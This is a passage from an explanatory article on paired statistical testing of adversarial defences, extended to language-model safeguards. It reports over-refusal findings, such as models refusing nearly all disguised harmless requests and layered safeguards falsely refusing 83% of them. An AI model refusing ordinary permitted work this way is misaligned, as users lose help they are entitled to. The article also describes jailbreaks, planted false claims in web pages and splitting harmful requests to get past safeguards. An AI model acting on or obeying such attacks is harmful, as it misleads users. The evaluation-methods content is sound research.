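For M3 to M5, the calculation is (126 − 144)² ÷ 270 = 1.2. Two equally robust models would differ by this much or more in about 27% of such tests, so the gain of 0.9 points is not distinguishable from noise. The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 2.5. The standard error is 0.82 points, but would be 1.56 if the pairing were ignored.

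McNemar's test only compares the number of gains with the number of losses, so a high p-value doesn't mean that the update did no harm. The statistic would be zero if 500 predictions flipped in each direction. The attack broke M5 on 126 images where it had failed against M3, whether or not the average improved.

When few predictions flip, the choice of McNemar test version matters. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The exact version, which textbooks recommend for small samples, was far too conservative. At a nominal 5% level, its false alarm rate was below 4% in every scenario, so it also missed real differences. The simple formula's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points.

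They recommend the mid-p version, whose false positive rate never exceeded 5% and which missed few real differences. It adds the coin-toss probabilities of all splits more lopsided in the same direction than the observed one, plus half the probability of the observed split, and doubles the total. With one flip in one direction and seven in the other, this gives 2 × (1/256 + ½ × 8/256) = 0.039. The exact version gives 0.070 and the simple formula 0.034, so the choice of version can decide whether a result is significant at the usual 5% level.

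### Rare cells and sample size

Each cell also needs its own confidence interval. For k inputs out of N, the Wilson interval works well even when k is small:

(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k × (N − k) ÷ N + 0.96)) ÷ (N + 3.84)

In the invented test on 1,000 images, the defence broke 10 images outright. The interval for this cell runs from 0.5% to 1.8%, so the true rate could be half the measured 1% or nearly double it. For an empty cell, a quick upper limit on the rate is 3 ÷ N, which is 0.15% for 2,000 images. These intervals account only for chance in which images are in the test set, not for adversarial examples that the attacks missed.

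How many inputs a tester needs to detect a 1% rate of new weaknesses depends on what "detect" means:

| Aim | Inputs needed |
|---|---|
| A 95% chance of seeing at least one | 299 |
| Estimating the rate to within half a point | about 1,500 |
| An 80% chance of detecting a net loss of one point when 13.5% of inputs flip | about 10,600 |

The first figure comes from solving 0.99ᴺ = 0.05. The last uses a formula for paired tests from Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*. If d is the share of inputs that flip in either direction and δ is the net change, then:

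N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − δ²) ÷ δ²

The 13.5% is the total for M3 to M5. Detecting a net gain of 0.9 points with that many flips would require about 13,000 images, but CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images. Flips in both directions add noise, so a small net change is much harder to detect than the presence of new weaknesses.

Kotawala also warns against taking a common sample-size calculator's figure for two separate groups and multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the models' results. With three of the five tools and formulas compared, this gives about half the sample needed. For accuracies of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, it gave 515 instead of 1,028.

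All these figures are for independent inputs. Frames from one video or variants of one malicious program tend to flip together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent inputs. If each group contains m inputs and results within a group have a correlation of r, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1) × r. With ten variants per program and r = 0.2, that factor is 2.8. Kotawala found an extreme case in a set of exam questions for language models, where allowing for similar results within each subject raised the number of questions needed to compare one pair of models from 432 to 13,621.

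Random sampling is a poor way to find very rare weaknesses. If a defence creates a weakness on 1 in 10,000 inputs, a random sample of 2,000 inputs will miss it about 82% of the time. Targeted samples, such as all the malicious programs from one family, can help if the tester suspects where the problem lies.

### Flips that have nothing to do with the defence

Training the same network twice also produces flips. Yan and colleagues compared two ResNet-152 ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. Because their accuracy was equal, about half of these differences, or 5.2% of all images, must be negative flips.

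The location of adversarial examples can also depend on a network's starting weights. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) describes networks that differed in these weights but had the same design, training and overall robustness. The same attack found adversarial examples in quite different places around an image for each network.

A tester therefore needs a control, which is a second copy of the standard model trained with a different random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the training images. They attack this copy in the same way and count the flips between the two standard models. Only flips beyond that number are evidence against the defence. The control requires one more training run and one more full set of attacks. A purifier placed in front of an unchanged classifier doesn't need this control, because the classifier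 isn't retrained.

Angioni and colleagues had no such control, but their results can be roughly compared with those for the two ResNet-152 networks. On clean images, the update from M3 to M5 had 30% of the negative flips expected if the two models' errors were unrelated, compared with 31% for the ResNet-152 pair. The datasets differ, so the evidence is weak, but M5's new mistakes on clean images may be no more than retraining would produce. For robustness, the figure was 27%, and there is no retrained pair to compare it with.

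One retrained copy may not be enough. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small digit classifiers that differed only in their seeds, then used a program that tries to prove, for each image, that no adversarial example exists within a given budget. The standard deviation across classifiers was 0.06 points for accuracy but 28.9 points for the share of images with a proof. In eleven papers that claimed to improve such proofs, the largest gain was 9.85 points, and none gave a confidence interval.

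That comparison probably exaggerates the problem for defences. The classifiers had no robustness training, and the largest variation occurred at a budget where the success rate was falling from 82% to 22% over a small range. Jiang and Singh's adversarially trained networks varied by less than one point between runs. But an average can stay stable while the results for individual images change, so the tester still has to count how many predictions flip.

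Choosing the best of several seeds doesn't solve the problem. Le and Cao split their 100 test images in half and checked whether seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlations were at least 0.97 for the digits, but as low as 0.31 for photographs of frost on Mars.

### Defences that give different answers each time

With a randomised defence, the same altered image can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. If the defence labels the image correctly with probability p and the attempts are independent, it withstands N attempts with probability pᴺ. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, point out that an attacker can exploit this by sending the same file again.

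Suppose two defences are both 90% accurate under attack. One is random and labels each image correctly with probability p = 0.9 on every attempt. The other always labels the same 90% of the images correctly and the rest wrongly. After ten attempts per image, the first defence has withstood every attempt on only about 35% of the images, while the second has done so on 90%. The threat model should therefore state how many attempts the attacker gets.

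A tester can measure how much randomness contributes to a defence's robustness by making the defence add the same noise every time. Lucas and colleagues did this with three defences. Two of them, a smoothing defence that takes a vote over noisy copies and one that refines noisy inputs with an energy-based model, were about as robust with fixed noise as with fresh noise. The third, a diffusion purifier called DiffPure, had 88% robust accuracy with fresh noise, 67% with a single fixed pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. With three patterns, it matched the fresh-noise result. Most of DiffPure's measured robustness therefore doesn't depend on fresh noise. The 21-point gap between fresh noise and a single pattern could be real protection, or the attack may have worked poorly against changing noise.

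The measured accuracy also depends on how the tester scores the attack. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a diffusion purifier using 64 images that were classified correctly at the start. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the second half of the attack's 100 steps and was 21.9% at its lowest, and the worst-case estimate was 14.1%. Some of the errors came from the purifier's own variation, which can make it mislabel an image it usually gets right. The lowest figure therefore suits an attacker with many attempts but understates accuracy against an attacker with only one.

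These tests are also slow. The successful attack in *Keep It Real* took two days on two high-end graphics processors. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) saves time by running the attack once, then scoring the defence on 50 classifications of each finished image. For one defence, this scoring took 27 seconds per image, while a full attack took 13 minutes. Scores from a single run of the defence were unstable even when the attack had averaged its gradients over 20 runs.

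For the joined table, the tester can count an input as robust if the defence is right in most of the 50 runs, or only if it is right in all of them, and should apply the same rule to clean inputs. Even being right in all 50 runs doesn't establish safety against an attacker who can keep trying, because that result is compatible with a p of 0.94. At that value, the defence would almost certainly fail at least once in 100 attempts.

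### Many comparisons and repeated tuning

A test with five attacks and ten classes allows 50 comparisons. If the defence changed nothing and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, even 20 independent comparisons would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. The tester should choose one main comparison in advance, such as the net change in worst-case robust accuracy, and correct the others for multiple comparisons.

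There are three common corrections. Suppose McNemar's test gives p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.020, 0.035 and 0.30 for five attacks.

- Bonferroni's method divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons. Only the first value is below 0.01.
- Holm's method compares the smallest value with 0.05 ÷ 5, the next with 0.05 ÷ 4 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The first two values pass. Like Bonferroni's method, it limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%, but it misses fewer real effects.
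- The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results. It finds the largest k for which the kth smallest value is at most 0.05 × k ÷ 5 and accepts the first k results. Here it accepts four.

Holm's method is suitable for supporting a claim that a defence does harm against a particular attack, and Benjamini–Hochberg for finding suspicious classes that the tester will recheck on new images. Neither method justifies leaving cells out of the report.

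Developers can also unintentionally fit a defence to the test images. Suppose someone tests 20 versions of an ineffective defence on 2,000 images, and the measured gains have independent random errors of 0.8 points. On average, the best version will appear to gain about 1.5 points. Angioni and colleagues avoided this by setting aside 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images for tuning and using the test images only for the final results.

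A defence can adapt to the attacks used to develop it, and testing on new images won't correct for this. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing only with the attack used in training, even if it is the strongest one known, because the defence may have learned to mask the gradients that attack follows. A developer who keeps adjusting a defence until it passes AutoAttack runs the same risk. It is safer to tune against one set of attacks and keep another for the final test, ideally with someone else designing the adaptive attack.

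### A compact report

The table below gives the full worst-case result for the invented test on 1,000 images. The last column is a control, also invented, that compares the standard model with a retrained copy of itself.

| Standard model → other model | Defended model | 95% interval | Retrained standard model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust → robust | 480 | 44.9–51.1% | 490 |
| Robust → fragile | 40 | 3.0–5.4% | 36 |
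| Robust → wrong | 10 | 0.5–1.8% | 4 |
| Fragile → robust | 70 | 5.6–8.8% | 34 |
| Fragile → fragile | 200 | 17.6–22.6% | 240 |
| Fragile → wrong | 30 | 2.1–4.3% | 26 |
| Wrong → robust | 30 | 2.1–4.3% | 5 |
| Wrong → fragile | 20 | 1.3–3.1% | 25 |
| Wrong → wrong | 120 | 10.1–14.2% | 140 |
| Change in robust accuracy | +5.0 points | +2.6 to +7.4 points | −0.1 points |

The table should come with the threat model, the settings of every attack, the number of seeds and the same table for each attack.

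In this example, the gain in robust accuracy is clear, with a McNemar statistic of 16.7. The evidence of harm is weaker, because the defended model lost robustness on 50 images and the retrained copy lost it on 40. If 15 images are in both groups, 35 lost robustness only with the defence and 25 only with retraining, so McNemar's test gives a statistic of 1.7 and a p-value of 0.20. The defence may have created a few weaknesses of its own, but distinguishing a 5% loss rate from a 4% one would take several thousand more images and more than one retrained copy.

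## Applying the method to language-model safeguards

A safeguard for a language model can be extra training, a filter on the model's input, or a check on its answer before the user sees it. A tester can still compare the system with and without the safeguard on the same inputs, but scoring the results is harder than for a classifier. A request may have many right answers instead of a single true label, so a judge (a person or, more often, another language model) has to grade each answer. There is also no simple norm for limiting how an attacker may change a text. A safeguard can also fail by refusing harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal.

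The right response also depends on the attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model help with something that its developer trained it to refuse, so the model should refuse. In other attacks, the user asks an ordinary question, but someone else has planted false or malicious text in a page that the model reads. That user needs a correct answer, so a refusal is still a failure, although it is better than a wrong answer.

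### An outcome table with refusals

For planted text, the tester asks each question twice, once with harmless pages and once with the attacker's. Refusal is a third possible outcome, as it is for classifiers that can abstain. Here is an invented result for 100 questions:

| Harmless version | Attacked: correct | Attacked: wrong | Attacked: refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40 | 20 | 15 | 75 |
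| Wrong | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Refused | 1 | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Total | 43 | 27 | 30 | 100 |

The model answers 27 attacked questions wrongly, but even without an attack it answers 6 of these wrongly and refuses 1. It refuses 30 attacked questions, but it refuses 13 of these in their harmless version too, so those 13 refusals are not evidence that the safeguard detected an attack.

The tester joins the tables for the system with and without the safeguard to see what the safeguard changes. The three states used for classifiers need only small changes. A question is robust if the system answers the harmless version correctly and either answers the attacked version correctly or refuses it. It is fragile if the system answers the harmless version correctly but the attacked version incorrectly. It is wrong if the system answers the harmless version incorrectly or refuses it. The system above is robust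 on 55 questions, fragile on 20 and wrong on 25. A system that refuses everything would be wrong on all 100, even though no attack on it would succeed.

In a jailbreak test, the request is harmful to begin with, so the tester pairs it with a harmless request on the same topic and disguises both in the same way. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*. Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones in plain text, but 99% of each when they were disguised. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the disguised harmful requests and only 30% of the disguised harmless ones. A test that used only harmful requests would rank Llama as the safer model, even though its refusals of disguised requests did not depend on whether they were harmful.

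Zhang and colleagues also compared successive training stages of a third model, Tülu 3. Between the first and last stages, the refusal rate for disguised harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, which could be due to chance, while the rate for disguised harmless requests fell from 79% to 48%. The gap between the two rates grew by 26 points (95% confidence interval 14 to 38). A test without harmless requests would not have shown this improvement.

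### False claims in web pages

Some search engines now use a language model to write an answer from the pages they find. Publishers rewrite their pages so that these engines will use them, a practice called generative engine optimisation. In *Counter-GEO-Bench*, Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) tested safeguards against attackers who use the same techniques to spread false claims.

The researchers started with 1,000 queries, each with five web pages, and had a language model rewrite one of the five pages in two ways. The harmless rewrite improves the structure and tone but keeps every fact. The other adds a particular false claim with invented support. Both rewrites passed automatic quality checks for 250 queries. The researchers removed three of these by hand, leaving 247 queries, each with an original page, a harmless rewrite and a rewrite with a false claim.

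The harmless rewrite is an important control. Without it, a filter that blocked every heavily optimised page would appear to detect false claims. The harmless and false versions aren't perfectly matched, because in the false version the researchers also changed the addresses of authoritative sites such as Wikipedia to look like those of blogs or review sites.

They tested four safeguards on three language models. Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 3 are general safety filters, used here to remove passages they classify as harmful before the model reads them. NeMo Self-Check asks the model whether the passages support its draft answer, and replaces unsupported drafts with a refusal. C-GEO Guard is the researchers' own filter, which they trained to recognise pages with false claims. A judge, Claude Opus 4.6, scored each attack as 1 if the answer stated the false claim without hedging, 0.5 if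 it hedged or also gave the truth, and 0 if it was correct. The table gives average attack success, and the last column gives accuracy on the original pages, averaged over the three models. All figures are percentages:

| Safeguard | Gemma-4 | Qwen-3.5 | Llama-4 | Average attack success | Accuracy, original pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.5 | 55.9 | 54.7 | 55.7 | 86.0 |
| Granite Guardian | 51.4 | 53.8 | 56.9 | 54.0 | 85.7 |
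| Llama Guard 3 | 51.8 | 51.4 | 54.3 | 52.5 | 85.6 |
| NeMo Self-Check | 50.2 | 52.0 | 0.4 | 34.2 | 56.5 |
| C-GEO Guard | 30.6 | 29.4 | 27.5 | 29.2 | 86.2 |

Zheng and colleagues tested the differences with a paired bootstrap. They drew queries at random from the test set, allowing repeats, and compared two systems on the same draw. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the differences as the confidence interval. The bootstrap suits scores with three possible values, whereas McNemar's test requires each result to be a success or a failure. Granite Guardian's 1.7-point reduction was not significant, with an interval from an increase of 0.7 points to a reduction of 4.0 (p = 0.096). Llama Guard's 3.2-point reduction was significant but small.

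The intervals for the three-model averages may be too narrow. The interval for undefended attack success, 53.1% to 58.2%, is about as wide as it would be if the models' results were unrelated. But the attack fully succeeded on all three models for 17.2% of the queries, compared with about 3% if the results were unrelated. Wider intervals could matter for Llama Guard's small gain but hardly for C-GEO Guard's gain of 26.5 points.

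### What an attack-only average would have hidden

If only attacked queries were averaged, NeMo would appear to reduce attack success by 21 points, a highly significant result. Nearly all of that reduction came from Llama-4, where attack success fell to 0.4%. On that model, NeMo also blocked 98.4% of the queries with original pages, and accuracy on them fell from 82.4% to 1.8%. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between Llama-4 and the format of the checking prompt, and leave the result out of their average. With Qwen, NeMo blocked 12 queries with original pages and 8 with false claims, so there is no sign that it detected the attack there either.

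Granite Guardian's small average gain hides a 2.2-point rise in attack success on Llama-4. Even that figure is a net change. Compared with no safeguard, the outcome was worse on 74 queries and better on 57. The published counts fix most of the crossed table, leaving one unknown number, g, between 0 and 29:

| Llama-4 without a safeguard | With Granite: attack fails | Partly succeeds | Fully succeeds | Total |
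|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack fails | 37 | 29 − g | g | 66 |
| Partly succeeds | 43 − g | 4 + g | 45 | 92 |
| Fully succeeds | 6 + g | 8 | 75 − g | 89 |
| Total | 86 | 41 | 120 | 247 |

Zheng and colleagues suggest that the 74 worse outcomes occurred because the filter removed passages that contradicted the false claim. Their figures don't support this as the main cause. Granite removed only 0.61% of about 2,780 passages, or roughly 17, so it could have changed what the model read for at most about 17 queries, but the outcome changed on 131.

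At least 114 other changes must come from variation in the answers or the judging, or from some other difference between the two runs. Ordinary variation is usually much smaller. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that between 1.2% and 2.3% of outcomes changed when researchers reran models on maths questions with identical settings. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the average flip rate for decisions to refuse was 7.8% at the least random setting. Here the figure is 53%. Random variation should also leave the totals about the same, but partial successes fell from 92 to 41, which suggests a systematic difference between the runs. Even setting these problems aside, a split at least as uneven as 74 to 57 would occur by chance about 16% of the time. The paired table shows large changes that the average hides, but it doesn't show that Granite caused them. A second run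 without any safeguard would have helped to test this, but the paper reports none.

The evidence for C-GEO Guard is stronger. It blocked 10.3% of passages in the false version but only 2.3% in the original and 2.2% in the harmless rewrite, so it wasn't simply blocking optimised text. Its advantage shrank when the attacks looked less like its training data. With Qwen as the model, it cut attack success by 26.5 points on the main benchmark but by only 16.2 points when a different language model wrote the attacks from independent instructions. Nobody has tried an adaptive attack on it, so its measured attack success is a lower bound.

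### When the judge makes mistakes

To check the judge, two people scored 150 of the answers given without a safeguard. The judge agreed with the first person on 124 answers and with the second on 137, while the two people agreed with each other on 123. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 between the judge and the first person, 0.87 between the judge and the second, and 0.73 between the two people. No answer was scored as a complete failure by one scorer and a full success by another. This agreement is good but doesn't show that the judge is equally accurate on answers from a system with a safeguard.

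That matters because a change in the judge's errors can look like a change in safety. In Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, a formula links the rate that a judge reports to the true rate. Applied to attacks, with s as the true success rate, it is:

judged success rate = s × sensitivity + (1 − s) × (1 − specificity)

A judge's sensitivity is the share of successful attacks that it marks as successful, and its specificity is the share of failed attacks that it marks as failed. Suppose that attacks succeed 50% of the time both with and without a safeguard. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the measured success rate is also 50%. If the safeguard only makes the model hedge more, and this lowers the judge's sensitivity to 60%, the measured rate falls to 35%, so the safeguard appears to cut attack success by 15 percentage points when it has no effect.

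*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both error rates from answers that people have labelled, then solving the formula for the true rate:

s = (judged success rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the correction gives the right figure of 50% if the tester uses error rates measured with the safeguard. With rates measured without it, the correction gives 31%, which makes the false gain larger. Fiedler found a real case, on a set of biology questions, where using shared error rates for two models made the better one appear worse with high confidence. The tester therefore needs a human-labelled sample from each system.

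Automatic judges can have high error rates. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), three language models acting as judges caught between 6% and 65% of harmful answers, while a classifier built for the task caught 97%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels to check four safety judges on answers from attacked models. On a balanced sample, the judges did little better than guessing, which would be right half the time. For plain harmful requests, one judge was right on 45% of one model's answers and 58% of another's. The second paper's figures exaggerate the everyday error rate, because people labelled only answers that another automatic judge had marked as harmful, which left out the easy refusals.

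### Several attack types against several safeguards

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tests 19 jailbreak methods and 15 safeguards. It limits the number of attempts instead of setting a perturbation budget, and counts a harmful request as a success for the attacker if any attempt works. Even without a jailbreak method, Vicuna, an older model, complied with 58% of plain harmful requests within 5 attempts and 98% within 80. A method allowed 80 attempts would therefore look far better than one allowed 5, even if neither had any effect.

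No single safeguard was best against every attack. A combination of safeguards at three stages stopped every successful attack on GPT-5.4-mini but made the model refuse 7.6% of 250 harmless requests. Without safeguards, it refused none of them, so all 19 refusals are negative flips. The average quality score for ordinary answers did not reflect these refusals and rose by 1.4%. With a lighter combination, the model refused only 1.2% of the harmless requests, and attack success fell by 90%. Luo and Han chose their attacks by how well they worked on undefended models, and acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at a particular safeguard.

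In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) adapted their main attack to each of seven safeguards. A filter that looks for improbable text blocked every prompt of one attack type and none of another, a difference that an average would hide. A separate guard model cut attack success from 74% to 3% under one attack but let 19% through under another. When all seven safeguards ran together, the false-refusal rate was 83%, compared with the 60% expected from their separate results.

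The results also show why repeat runs matter. One safeguard sends several altered copies of a request to the model and takes a vote. Out of 300 paired attempts, 43 succeeded only without it and 15 only with it. Variation between runs could explain those 15 without the safeguard having created new weaknesses, because repeat runs of the attack on the undefended model had a correlation of only 0.62, which implies about 22 disagreements in each direction. The judge also adds noise, since it changed its verdict on 4.7% of repeated calls. It declined to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, many of them harmful, and counting these as failed attacks would have lowered measured attack success by 7 to 9 points for most of the safeguards.

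### Are these problems too vague to test?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (2025) that adversarial problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate for language models than they were for image classifiers. A harmful answer is much harder to define than a wrong label, and attackers may use almost any text instead of staying within a perturbation budget. It is also unclear which successes should count, since getting a model to repeat harmful text that the attacker supplied reveals no new weakness.

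Pairing can't supply the missing definition. The benchmark on web pages avoids this problem by giving each query a specific false claim and human-checked criteria for success. Similarly, Rando and colleagues recommend that scientific work focus on narrow problems that researchers can state precisely. However, researchers can learn little about other attacks from the benchmark's results.

Finding strong attacks is also harder. Text can't change by tiny amounts as pixels can, so gradients are less useful. In early 2025, people still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. A paired table built from weak attacks will miss weaknesses in both systems, no matter how many harmless requests the tester adds.

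Pairing helps more with evaluation. Harmless requests expose a safeguard that refuses everything, one of the problems Rando and colleagues raise. They also warn that some judges count any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack. Harmless requests can reveal this too. For example, Zhang and colleagues tried a yes-or-no judge that marked 61% to 70% of responses to plain harmless requests as jailbreaks.

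Pairing does not help when a safeguard and a judge miss the same harmful answers. In the extreme case, a safeguard could run the judge and block every answer the judge flags, which would guarantee a perfect score. Only people, or a judge built differently, can find the harmful answers that both miss. A few hundred harmless requests also cannot cover everything people do with a general-purpose model. When a company updates its model without notice, a comparison is fair only if both systems ran on the same version.

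Some researchers think jailbreaks are the simpler problem, because a model should never produce certain content whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that are harmless on their own. A table with one row per request would record a correct answer to each of these questions.
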